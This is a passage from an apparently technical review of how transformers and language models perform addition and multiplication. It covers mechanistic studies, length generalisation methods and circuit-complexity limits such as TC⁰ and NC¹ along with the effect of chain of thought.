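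This suggests that the models apply a similar rule in many columns and sometimes make errors, which accumulate. The test covered only one value of n, so it does not show that p stays the same for longer numbers. The formula also leaves out misalignment, where the model fails to find the right digits to add.

### Newer models and longer reasoning

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested newer models on 44 combinations of tasks and number formats, including arithmetic, comparisons and finding a particular digit. On the benchmark's longer numbers, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 40.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 82.2% to 50.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 fell from 92.5% to 63.4% with minimal reasoning, but only from 86.4% to 85.0% with extended reasoning, which used about 21 times as many tokens.

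These figures pool all the tasks, so they do not show how well the models add. The benchmark's division into shorter and longer numbers may also not match the range of lengths in the models' training data, which is not public. There seems to be no comparable published test of addition in models from late 2026.

When Altabaa and colleagues let GPT-5 reason before answering binary addition problems, 3% to 25% of its responses ran out of tokens, depending on the input format, and the researchers counted these as wrong. Excluding them would have raised accuracy at some lengths by as much as 58 percentage points, so part of the measured failure reflects the token limit.

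### Adding in one forward pass

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, including Llama 3 8B, solve arithmetic problems in which each number, including the answer, is a single token. They replaced the activity of one hidden unit at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. In the middle and later layers, about 200 units per layer (1.5%) were enough to perform each arithmetic operation.

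Most of these units respond to a simple pattern. For example, one unit responds to 226 − 68 because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Other units respond to patterns such as an even first number. The model outputs the correct answer, 158, because many units each raise its score a little. Removing the units that respond to one pattern reduced accuracy on problems with that pattern by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table.

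Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order. They studied three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also used, on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent a number a partly by its size and partly by its position on circles with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each T.

The line and the circles together form a kind of helix. Attention layers bring the helices for a and b together, and later layers turn them into the helix for a + b, much like the clock procedure for modular addition. For 47 + 38, the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, 5, and the circle with period 100 gives 85. The numbers 85 and 185 have the same position on every circle because all four periods divide 100, so only their positions on the line distinguish them.

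To test whether GPT-J, an older open model, uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its activity for one of the numbers with the fitted helix. The fitted helix had 86% as much effect on the correct answer as the model's own activity. They also found a sharp break in GPT-J's number representations at 100, which suggests that the helix for two-digit numbers does not simply continue to larger ones.

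The two accounts are largely compatible. A unit that responds to sums ending in 5 implements one of the heuristics and also detects a position on the circle with period 10. Nikankin and colleagues think such periodic features are only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix explains addition better than it explains some other tasks, such as whole-number division.

Long numbers also require carries. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B, which reads one digit at a time, adds three 10-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity for each column,

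Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

In their account, the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise with standard deviation σ. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the probability of a wrong carry is

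Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With σ = 0.05, the value they fitted for three numbers, an error is practically impossible at Φ = 1.51 but has a probability of 34% at Φ = 1.02. The model's errors did peak near whole values of Φ, and the formula explained about 80% of the variation in error rates. The fitted noise rose to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, even a carry with Φ exactly halfway between two whole numbers goes wrong about 4.6% of the time.

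Wen and colleagues tested this by reading the column sum and Φ from the model's activity and calculating a corrected digit when the model's answer didn't match them. A cautious version of this check raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. A stricter version scored 86.7% by itself, 90.5% when given the true column sum, and 96.0% when given the true carry, so the carry seems to be the main weakness.

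The formula also helps explain the failed carries that Bie and colleagues found. When two numbers are added, a borderline column gives the column on its left a Φ between 0.9 and 1.1. If the noise σ is small and Φ is spread evenly over this range, the average error rate for borderline carries is about 4σ. Keeping that rate to 1% would require a σ of only 0.0025, one-twentieth of the level in Qwen3-4B's three-number sums.

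Whether this counts as an algorithm depends partly on the range of inputs. Combining two helices is a genuine calculation for numbers from 0 to 99, but the experiments do not show that it works beyond that range. The formula for Φ is correct for numbers of any length, but when a long run of columns each add up to 9, the carry can depend on the difference between 0.9999999 and 1, which is too small to detect from a noisy estimate. The models seem to use an approximate algorithm that works on most random sums but is not guaranteed to work on every long one.

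### Finding the right digits at new lengths

Small transformers trained only on addition allow a cleaner test, because researchers know exactly which lengths were in the training data. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* recounts 2021 experiments by Rodrigo Nogueira and colleagues on models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters. Models trained on 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, but training on 30-digit numbers allowed some generalisation to 60 digits. Beyond a certain amount, more training data made little difference.

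A likely cause is how transformers track position. Suppose that each digit is one token, both inputs have n digits, and the inputs and the answer are written with the lowest digit first. To produce each digit of the answer, the network needs the digits n + 1 and 2n + 2 tokens earlier. These distances are 13 and 26 for 12-digit numbers, but 31 and 62 for 30-digit numbers. The network therefore has to change these distances with n, and a distance of 62 never occurs in training on sums of up to 12 digits.

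Most current language models use rotary encoding, in which the angle between two tokens' internal vectors depends on how far apart the tokens are. Ni argues that models fail at new lengths because they encounter distances, and therefore rotations, that training never covered. Another method, ALiBi, makes attention weaker with distance. It works better on longer ordinary text, but Ni argues that it suppresses the distant connections needed for carries.

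Reversing the digits makes the carries easier to compute. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) points out that the previous answer digit and the two input digits in its column then determine the next carry. The carry is 1 exactly when the two input digits add up to more than the answer digit. If they add up to 9, for example, an answer digit of 0 means the carry is 1, and a 9 means it is 0. The network no longer has to look past a run of columns that add up to 9, but it still has to find the right digits at each new length.

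Abacus embeddings, which Sean McLeish and colleagues introduced in 2024, address this second problem. They label each digit with its place in its own number, so corresponding digits have the same label whatever the length. During training, the labels start from a random value, so the network trains on high labels even when the numbers are short. Networks that also used reversed digits and repeated layers reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums after training on numbers of up to 20 digits.

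Position coupling, a similar method developed by Hanseul Cho and colleagues in the same year, gives the same position number to corresponding digits in both inputs and the answer. Networks trained to add numbers of 1 to 30 digits could then add numbers of up to 200 digits. In both methods, the designer supplies the column alignment, much as the designers of the shortest-path networks supplied the minimum.

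Self-training changes the training data instead. In 2025, Nayoung Lee and colleagues had a transformer solve sums slightly longer than those in its training set, trained it on its own answers, and repeated the process. It progressed from 10-digit to 100-digit addition without being given correct answers for the longer sums. But each round extends the training range, so the final result is not evidence that one fixed set of weights extrapolates from 10 digits to 100. Each round still requires a little extrapolation, and the answers have to be accurate enough not to spoil the next round.

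In 2024, Yongchao Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to 40 digits, and their best networks could add 100-digit numbers. But results varied greatly with the random starting weights and the order of the training examples, as they did for the sorting networks.

According to Ni, changes to digit order and position encoding work well in networks trained from scratch but often cannot be applied to large pretrained models. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) instead gives pretrained models a separate encoder for numbers and a decoder that writes the lowest digit first.

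### Writing addition into the weights

A transformer can also get the necessary weights without training. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent write addition into two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The agent added attention heads and hidden units to existing layers and worked out their weights by analysing the model. The agent could run the model only on sums of up to 12 digits. For longer sums, it could request an accuracy score for each length but could not see the problems.

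All ten attempts produced a model that solved all 3,000 sums in a final test, with 100 sums at each length from 1 to 30 digits. In one model, the new attention heads measure the length of the numbers and use it to set how far back later heads attend. This directly solves the problem of changing distances. Further layers compute the carry from a window of columns to the right, and the last layer outputs the digit.

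For comparison, Rivadeneira Quintero fine-tuned the larger model on 25,600 sums of up to 12 digits. The fine-tuned model got 91.5% of sums right at 1 to 12 digits, 13.0% at 13 to 20 and none at 21 to 30. So a transformer of this kind can represent addition at lengths where this training did not produce it. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the written version has extra units and does some calculations at higher precision. Rivadeneira Quintero also notes that there are better training methods for longer inputs.

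The written versions also have a finite carry window, so they can fail when 5 to 8 columns in a row, depending on the version, each add up to 9. Only about one in four random test sets would contain a run of five such columns. As with the sorting networks that failed on consecutive integers, a network can score perfectly on random inputs and still have a systematic weakness.

### How long the training examples must be

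In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer will tend to generalise to longer inputs on a task if a short RASP-L program solves that task at every length. RASP-L is a small programming language whose operations are meant to be easy for transformers to learn. Ordinary addition needs a long program because matching the columns requires calculations with positions. Reversing the answer and marking corresponding digits with the same label allow a much shorter one.

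Later researchers made the conjecture precise with C-RASP, a related language based on counting. A C-RASP program can count how many symbols so far meet a condition and compare weighted sums of these counts. To compute majority, it checks whether the number of ones minus the number of zeros is positive. Xinting Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that an idealised learner eventually generalises on tasks that C-RASP can express. Their theorem does not give the length of training examples at which this happens.

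*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no general formula can give that length, even for programs with only two layers of counting. The proof turns equations with whole-number unknowns, such as x · y = z, into C-RASP programs that accept a string only if the numbers of certain letters in it solve the equations. If someone could compute a sufficient length, they could check every string up to it and find out whether the equations have a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no procedure can determine this for all such equations.

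This is a worst-case result, and simpler cases have usable bounds. For majority, examples are long enough if their length is roughly the square of the largest constant in a one-layer program. For transformers that calculate with fixed precision, a length exponential in the size of the program is always enough, and some programs require it.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, also take the number of examples into account. They consider fixed-precision transformers without position encodings. For N random training strings of length up to K, they prove that the error rate on longer strings is, with high probability, at most

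constant / (N · a(K)).

Here a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent tries, each of which succeeds with probability 1/s, where s is the number of symbols in the alphabet. The threshold C depends on the sizes of the network and of the program it has to learn. Below C, the theorem gives no guarantee, however many examples there are.

Suppose s and C are both 10. Then a(K) is 10⁻¹⁰ for K = 10, about 7 × 10⁻⁶ for K = 20 and 0.55 for K = 100. Doubling the maximum length from 10 to 20 therefore reduces the number of examples the guarantee requires by a factor of about 70,000. Beyond 100, longer examples help very little, because a(K) cannot exceed 1.

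Henry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in transformers trained in the ordinary way. One task was to decide whether all 15 letters of an alphabet had appeared in a string, and the test strings were five times as long as the training strings. Making the training strings longer could greatly reduce the number of them needed.

The bound does not directly apply to addition, because the transformers it covers have no position encodings to match the columns. Its constants are also too large to give realistic training lengths. But the early experiments on addition are consistent with the bound, since training on 30-digit numbers helped when adding more examples did not.

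## Multiplying long numbers

Long multiplication uses carries like addition, but its columns contain many more terms. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and write aᵢ and bⱼ for the digits of the two numbers. The running sum in column k is

ĉₖ = (the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + the carry from column k − 1.

The last digit of ĉₖ goes into the answer and the rest carries over. In 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965, the products in column 3 add up to 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 = 48. Adding the carry of 1 from the previous column gives 49, so the answer digit is 9 and the next carry is 4. Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² digit products, so doubling their length quadruples the number of products.

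### Training without written steps

Transformers can fail to multiply numbers even when the numbers are only as long as those they trained on. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. A two-layer network got about 81% of the digits right but less than 1% of the complete answers. Longer training didn't help, and a twelve-layer network did no better.

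The networks quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest, but never the four in between. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 40-digit numbers multiplied by one-digit numbers, where the network learns the digits from both ends towards the middle, whatever order it writes them in. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the middle columns also contain the most digit products, with four in column 3 compared with one in column 0.

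The same two-layer design succeeded with a method called implicit chain of thought. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced a version in which the network first learns to write out intermediate steps before the answer, such as 48 + 360 for 12 × 34. Training then removes these steps a few tokens at a time until only the question and answer remain. Bai and colleagues' network, trained this way, solved all 1,000 test products without writing any steps.

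They reached 99% another way, by adding a loss that trained the network to predict the running sum ĉₖ at each answer digit. So two layers can represent four-digit multiplication, but ordinary training did not find the right weights. The networks that succeeded had the same architecture as the one that failed, so the architecture can't explain the failure. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* is therefore wrong to attribute it to an architecture that cannot store and retrieve intermediate results.

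The 1% figure also depends on the set-up. Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters, on 808,000 products without intermediate steps. It got 29% of four-digit products and 1% of five-digit products right. They also quote results of 95% and 90% for a model with two billion parameters. Bai and colleagues' claim that scaling does not help is true only of the two sizes they trained.

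GPT-2 Small reached 100% accuracy on four-digit products and 99% on nine-digit ones when the steps were gradually removed. Each length had its own training set, so these scores are not evidence of length generalisation either.

### What the successful network stores and retrieves

In the network trained with implicit chain of thought, each attention head in the first layer usually attends to one digit from each number. The network stores the result at the current position, and the second layer retrieves the results needed for each output digit. The hundreds digit depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus the carry from the tens column. To compute it, the second layer attends to the position of b₀, where the first layer has combined a₂ with b₀, and to the position of b₂, where it has combined the other two pairs. Another position supplies the pairs that determine the carry.

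Bai and colleagues describe this as storing products. But an attention head only forms a weighted sum of the vectors for two digits, so the multiplication presumably happens in the feedforward layers. The running sum ĉₖ was much easier to read from this network's activity than from the directly trained network's. Its digits also lie on circles, as numbers do in the models that add with helices, and one direction separates even digits from odd.

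This explains how a network can multiply four-digit numbers. The attention pattern is tied to particular positions, so there is little reason to expect it to work for a fifth digit.

### One rule on a grid

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication seems to need long-range connections only because researchers write the numbers in a row. Wei places the products of binary digits on a grid with 2n rows and n columns instead. The cell in row i and column j starts with aᵢbⱼ, lowest bits first, and the lower half starts empty. One rule then updates every cell at once:

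- Outside the first column, each value moves one row down and one column to the left.
- In the first column, each cell keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the quotient to the cell below as a carry. It also adds any value arriving from the second column.

For 5 × 7, the bits are 101 and 111. The starting grid has the rows 111, 000 and 111, followed by three rows of zeros. The first column, read from top to bottom, changes as follows:

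| Step | Ones | Twos | Fours | Eights | Sixteens | Thirty-twos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After step 2, all the digit products have reached the first column, which adds up to 1 + 2 + 8 + 8 + 16 = 35. The remaining steps only resolve carries. Step 5 gives 1 + 2 + 32 = 35. Step 6 changes nothing, so the process stops.

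Wei trained a neural cellular automaton to carry out this rule, using a small network that computes each cell's next value from the cell and its eight neighbours, with the same weights everywhere. The 321-parameter network was trained for 15 seconds on numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It then correctly multiplied every pair tested, up to 4,096 bits (about 1,230 decimal digits), with 50 random pairs at each of the longer lengths. Training succeeded from all ten random starts, while a version with 81 parameters succeeded from three of ten.

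### Rounding after every step

The longest products took 4,106 steps. If each step added an error of 0.001 in the same direction, a value would be off by about 4 at the end. To prevent this, the system rounds every cell to the nearest whole number after each step. Rounding removes any error below 0.5, so an output of 1.03 becomes exactly 1. An earlier paper, *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026), compares this to copying digital recordings, which, unlike analogue tapes, do not get noisier with each copy. The same approach extended addition from 16 digits to a million without errors.

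The values in the grid also stay small. Outside the first column they are always 0 or 1. A cell in the first column can receive at most a remainder of 1, a carry of 1 and an arriving 1, so its value never exceeds 3, and a 3 already occurs in 7 × 7. Longer numbers need more cells and more steps, but they create few, if any, new local patterns. The system therefore extrapolates to longer numbers while its network mostly interpolates. The learned multiplier in the factorial example had to extrapolate because its inputs grew at every step.

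There are fewer than 10,000 possible neighbourhoods, so checking the network on all of them could prove it correct at every length. Wei reports testing it only on random pairs.

Rounding was not enough for five other models that Wei trained on the same grid. Three were transformers with different position encodings or none, one was Mamba, which reads the grid as a sequence, and one was a network that processes each cell separately. Wei reports that all five predicted single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat them, and got no products right beyond the training lengths. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention spreading over more cells as the grid grows.

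That explanation is plausible, but only three of the five models are a useful comparison, because the other two, as described, could not have predicted single steps perfectly. One processes each cell separately, so it has no information about values arriving from neighbours. The other is a transformer without position encoding, which gives the same output for any two cells with the same value. In the first step of 5 × 7, the 1 in the top left corner has to stay 1 while the 1 beside it has to become 0.

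### How much the layout explains

The grid already contains every digit product when the network starts. Wei's program has paired each bit of one number with each bit of the other, including the lowest bit of one and the highest bit of the other, which are far apart when the numbers are written in a row. The successful transformer had to learn this pairing in its first attention layer, for four-digit numbers. The cellular automaton learned only the steps after the pairing, but they worked at every length tested.

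Training also supplied the correct next state at every step. Each cell's input included both its value v and cos(πv), which is 1 when v is even and −1 when v is odd. The remainder is then (1 − cos πv)/2 and the carry is v/2 − 1/4 + cos(πv)/4, so both are linear in the inputs. The network still had to detect the first column from special values around the edge of the grid, move the other values diagonally, and combine the remainder, carry and arriving value correctly. It did learn a rule from examples, but one much simpler than multiplication.

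Other systems have multiplied long numbers without this grid. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced the Neural GPU, which receives the two binary numbers in a row and applies the same local layers once for each input symbol. Its training data contained only questions and answers. After training on numbers of up to 20 bits, the best networks made no errors on random 2,000-bit numbers, though usually only a few of 729 training runs generalised that far.

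In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) found that such networks still fail on unusual inputs. One network multiplied random 100-digit decimal numbers almost perfectly and could calculate 2 × 2, but it failed when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. They also found evidence that nearly discrete states help. The Neural GPU cuts off its activations at fixed limits. Without this cutoff, the share of small networks that passed tests on longer inputs fell from 41% to 29% across 13 tasks.

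In these experiments, aligning the two numbers one above the other made addition easier but, unexpectedly, made multiplication harder. The network in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) failed to learn decimal multiplication until the researchers wrote each digit as four bits. With this encoding, two of five networks trained on five-digit numbers had less than 1% error on 50-digit ones.

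In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained a network to control a head that reads and writes symbols as it moves over a grid. At the start, the grid contains only the two numbers, written in a row. The training data record each symbol read, symbol written and move during long multiplication, but not the internal states of the program that generated the data. The network always writes a definite symbol, so small errors in its output do not build up on the grid. Papazov and colleagues also extracted a finite set of rules from trained networks and proved that these rules correctly multiply numbers of any length.

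| System | Digit products supplied | Steps shown in training | Longest training numbers | Longest numbers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and Sutskever | No | No | 20 bits | 2,000 bits |
| Wei | Yes | Yes | 6 bits | 4,096 bits |
| Papazov and colleagues | No | Yes | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |

All three systems repeat a fixed rule for as many steps as the input requires, which seems to matter more than Wei's particular layout. Showing the steps during training probably improves reliability, since the Neural GPU, which was trained only on answers, rarely generalised that far.

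### Errors in language models

When language models multiply two numbers incorrectly, their answers are often close to the correct ones. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplication problems, from one digit times one digit to three digits times four digits. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. For 47 × 36 = 1,692, a 1.1% error is about 19.

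When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still had the right parity (even or odd) 92.7% of the time. Random wrong digits would match in 44.4% of cases, because four of the nine wrong digits have the right parity. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model represents parity more reliably than the exact digit, which would fit the circular representations found in other models. It may also be that parity is simpler to learn, because it depends only on the inputs' remainders after division by 20, which gives 400 combinations, while the exact digit depends on their remainders after division by 100, which gives 10,000.

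Two other Qwen models showed the pattern more weakly, at 68% and 69.5%, and Llama and Gemma models were close to chance. In the highest columns, most of Qwen3.5-2B's errors were off by one instead. The formula for noisy carries in addition did not fit multiplication, possibly because the carries are much larger. In 99 × 99, for example, the tens column carries 17.

*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) reports a controlled test of larger models, in which accuracy fell sharply as the numbers got longer. The numbers were given as text, images and audio. In separate checks, the models read them correctly more than 99% of the time, so most errors came from the calculation. For typed numbers without zeros, the curve fitted to GPT-5.4's results gives an accuracy of 99% at three digits by three, 68% at four by four and under 1% at five by five. If each digit product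 had the same independent chance of error at both lengths, accuracy would fall only from 68% at four by four to about 54% at five by five. The error rate for each digit product therefore seems to rise with length, although the choice of curve affects how steep the decline looks.

Gemini 3.1 Pro began to fail only when both numbers had about ten digits. It used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models, so it probably wrote out much more of the calculation. Writing out steps had already helped GPT-4, which got 4% of products of two four-digit numbers right without steps and 77% with them in the comparison by Deng and colleagues.

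Somewhat newer models did better in an informal check. In *LLM Mental Math*, the programmer sanand0 (2025) asked models for seven products, five times each, and added newer models in June 2026. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, including all five for 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. No model had solved that product in May 2025, but the expected answer contained an error, so the comparison is imperfect. Seven fixed products are too few to show how accuracy changes with length, and the questions had been public for a year. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30 out of 35 despite its strong results in the controlled test, so differences in how much the models wrote before answering may have affected the scores.

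## Composing permutations: what a fixed number of layers can compute

The networks that multiplied very long numbers all ran for more steps on longer numbers. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this within one forward pass. To study what this limit rules out, theorists use the simple task of tracking five objects through a series of shuffles.

Suppose the objects A, B, C, D and E lie in a row. One shuffle swaps the first two objects, and another moves the first object to the end. Swapping and then moving gives A C D E B, but moving and then swapping gives C B D E A, so the result depends on which shuffle comes first. Given a sequence of n shuffles, the system has to work out the final order of the objects. Five objects have only 120 possible orders, however long the sequence is, so a longer input is harder only because it has more steps.

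### Circuits and their depth

The theory compares neural networks with circuits made of logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that do not depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the circuit takes when there is enough hardware.

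A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a task at every length n takes a family of circuits, one for each n. Theorists sort tasks by how fast circuit depth has to grow with n. In the three classes below, circuit size can grow at most polynomially in n, which excludes giant lookup tables. The examples come from *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

| Class | Gates | Depth | Example tasks |
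|---|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Constant | Adding two numbers |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus majority | Constant | Parity, sorting, multiplying two numbers |
| NC¹ | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Proportional to log n | Composing shuffles of five objects |

Each class contains the one above it. TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰, because AC⁰ circuits cannot compute parity or majority. Mathematicians have not proved that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, although most of them believe it is.

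Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that one forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve tasks in TC⁰. A layer consists of additions, multiplications, divisions, exponentials and comparisons. Most of these involve a fixed number of values, but attention sums over all n input positions. Majority gates can add n numbers at constant depth, so a constant-depth circuit can compute the whole layer. Stacking 32 layers makes the circuit 32 times as deep, but a longer input increases only its width.

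The proof assumes that the number of bits in each stored value grows in proportion to log n. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) showed that transformers remain in TC⁰ even when the number of bits is polynomial in n. Less precision can make the limit stricter. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analysed transformers that store every value in a fixed number of bits and round after each addition. These can only solve tasks in AC⁰, so they cannot compute parity on long enough inputs.

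### Barrington's theorem

In 1986, David Barrington proved that shuffles of five objects can express every task in NC¹. The main idea is a way to compute the AND of two bits, x and y, with shuffles. Let P and Q be two shuffles, and let P⁻¹ and Q⁻¹ be the shuffles that undo them. The procedure applies P, Q, P⁻¹ and Q⁻¹ in that order, but skips P and P⁻¹ if x is 0 and skips Q and Q⁻¹ if y is 0. If x is 0, only Q and Q⁻¹ remain, and they cancel. Likewise, P and P⁻¹ cancel if y is 0. So the objects can end up in a new order only if x and y are both 1.

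With five objects, some choices of P and Q make the combined result a shuffle of the same type as P, so it can take the place of P in a larger formula, and so on. With four objects or fewer, repeated nesting eventually leaves the objects where they started. Each level of nesting multiplies the number of shuffles by four, so a formula with log₂ n levels needs about n² shuffles, which is still polynomial in n.

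A constant-depth circuit can translate any NC¹ task into a list of shuffles in this way, which is why theorists call the shuffle task complete for NC¹. If TC⁰ circuits could compose shuffles of five objects, they could solve every task in NC¹, and the two classes would be equal. So the claim that a fixed-depth transformer cannot follow five objects through arbitrarily many shuffles depends on the unproved belief that the classes differ. With four objects, the task is in TC⁰.

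### Ten rounds for 1,024 shuffles

The depth can grow more slowly than the number of shuffles. Two neighbouring shuffles always combine into one, and a system can combine all the pairs at once. Repeating this reduces 1,024 shuffles to 512, then 256, and so on, until one is left after 10 rounds. Working from left to right takes 1,023 combinations, one after another. The pairwise method takes the same number but does 512 of them in the first round.

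Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed how a transformer can compose n shuffles. One version repeats a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, then adds nine final layers, so it needs 89 layers for 1,024 shuffles. Its weights are the same for every n. If the layers can all have different weights, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, or 45 for 1,024 shuffles.

The same formula gives a length that a transformer of known depth can handle. A transformer with 32 layers can fit six rounds, enough for 64 shuffles, and one with 80 layers can fit 18 rounds, enough for 262,144 shuffles. Merrill and Sabharwal give higher figures, 107 and 440,000, apparently because they allow a fractional number of rounds.

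They also trained transformers on sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles, using only the 60 shuffles that consist of an even number of swaps. The network had to output the combined shuffle at every position. For each depth from 6 to 24 layers, they recorded the furthest position n at which the best network was still at least 95% accurate. The results fitted the line

depth = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8,

so doubling the number of shuffles took about five more layers. According to this line, 24 layers are enough for about 310 shuffles.

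Making the networks wider helped much less. With six layers, doubling the width added about seven shuffles. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of more than 10¹⁴ to match the 24-layer one, but the trend is based on only four widths. Training and test sequences had the same lengths, so the experiment measures how much a network of a given depth can learn, not whether it extrapolates to longer inputs.

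### Long products and long sums

A task that people solve in n dependent steps doesn't always need more depth as n grows. For example, William Hesse, Eric Allender and David Barrington proved in 2002 that TC⁰ circuits can multiply n numbers, so the depth stays constant while the width grows. In 2014 they withdrew part of a corollary in *Corrigendum to “Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication”*, but the theorem stands.

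The method works with remainders. For example, it can find the remainder when 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 is divided by 7 by adding exponents. Divided by 7, the powers 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which are all the possible non-zero remainders. The factors 1 to 5 therefore correspond to the exponents 0, 2, 1, 4 and 5, which add up to 12. Since 3⁶ leaves 1, so does 3¹², and so does 5!, which is 120 = 17 × 7 + 1. The same method gives a remainder of 10 when 5! is divided by 11 and 3 when it is divided by 13. The only whole number from 0 to 1,000 with these three remainders is 120.

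A circuit can process all the primes at the same time. For each one, it looks up the exponents and adds them, which majority gates can do at constant depth. The hard part is turning the remainders back into ordinary digits at constant depth. No similar method is known for composing shuffles of five objects, where the order matters, unlike when adding exponents.

Computing n! is therefore not inherently serial if the input is n written as a row of n marks. Li and colleagues proved that fixed-depth transformers can solve every task in TC⁰, provided that their width can grow polynomially with n and that each n can have its own weights. This is consistent with the growth argument against a fixed ReLU network, because that argument concerns the size of a single output number. If n is written in decimal, the length of n! grows exponentially with the length of the input, so no circuit of polynomial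 size can output it, whatever its depth. For example, 1,000 has four digits and 1,000! has 2,568.

Long addition needs even less. A circuit can determine whether a carry enters a column by using a separate AND gate to check each column where the carry might have started, then combining the results with an OR gate, so addition is in AC⁰.

Li and colleagues proved that fixed-depth transformers can solve every AC⁰ task, including multi-digit addition, if their width can grow, even when they store each value in a fixed number of bits. Chiang cites constructions of transformers that check whether brackets are properly nested. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is therefore wrong to claim that transformers with constant depth and finite precision cannot compute multi-digit addition, and its claim that they cannot recognise nested languages is too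 broad. The failures of language models on long sums need another explanation, such as errors in lining up the digits.

### What written steps add

When a language model writes a token and reads it back, the result of one forward pass becomes an input to the next, so writing T tokens allows up to T passes in succession. For the shuffle task, the model can write down the current order of the objects after each shuffle, so each pass only has to apply one shuffle.

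Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant depth can simulate any circuit with T gates if it writes out roughly T intermediate steps, each giving the output of one gate. The positional encoding at each step specifies the next gate and where its inputs are, and attention retrieves their values. This construction allows different weights for each input length, so it does not show that one trained model could use the method at new lengths.

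In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), a single transformer works for all n. The number of written steps makes a large difference:

| Written steps | What a fixed-depth transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still at most TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Any task that needs only a fixed number of states, including the shuffles |
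| Polynomial in n | Every yes-or-no task that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved a weaker limit on what a model can compute with log n chain-of-thought steps, and Li and colleagues later tightened it to TC⁰. With two possible tokens and 10 steps, there are only 1,024 chains of thought. A circuit can test all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written.

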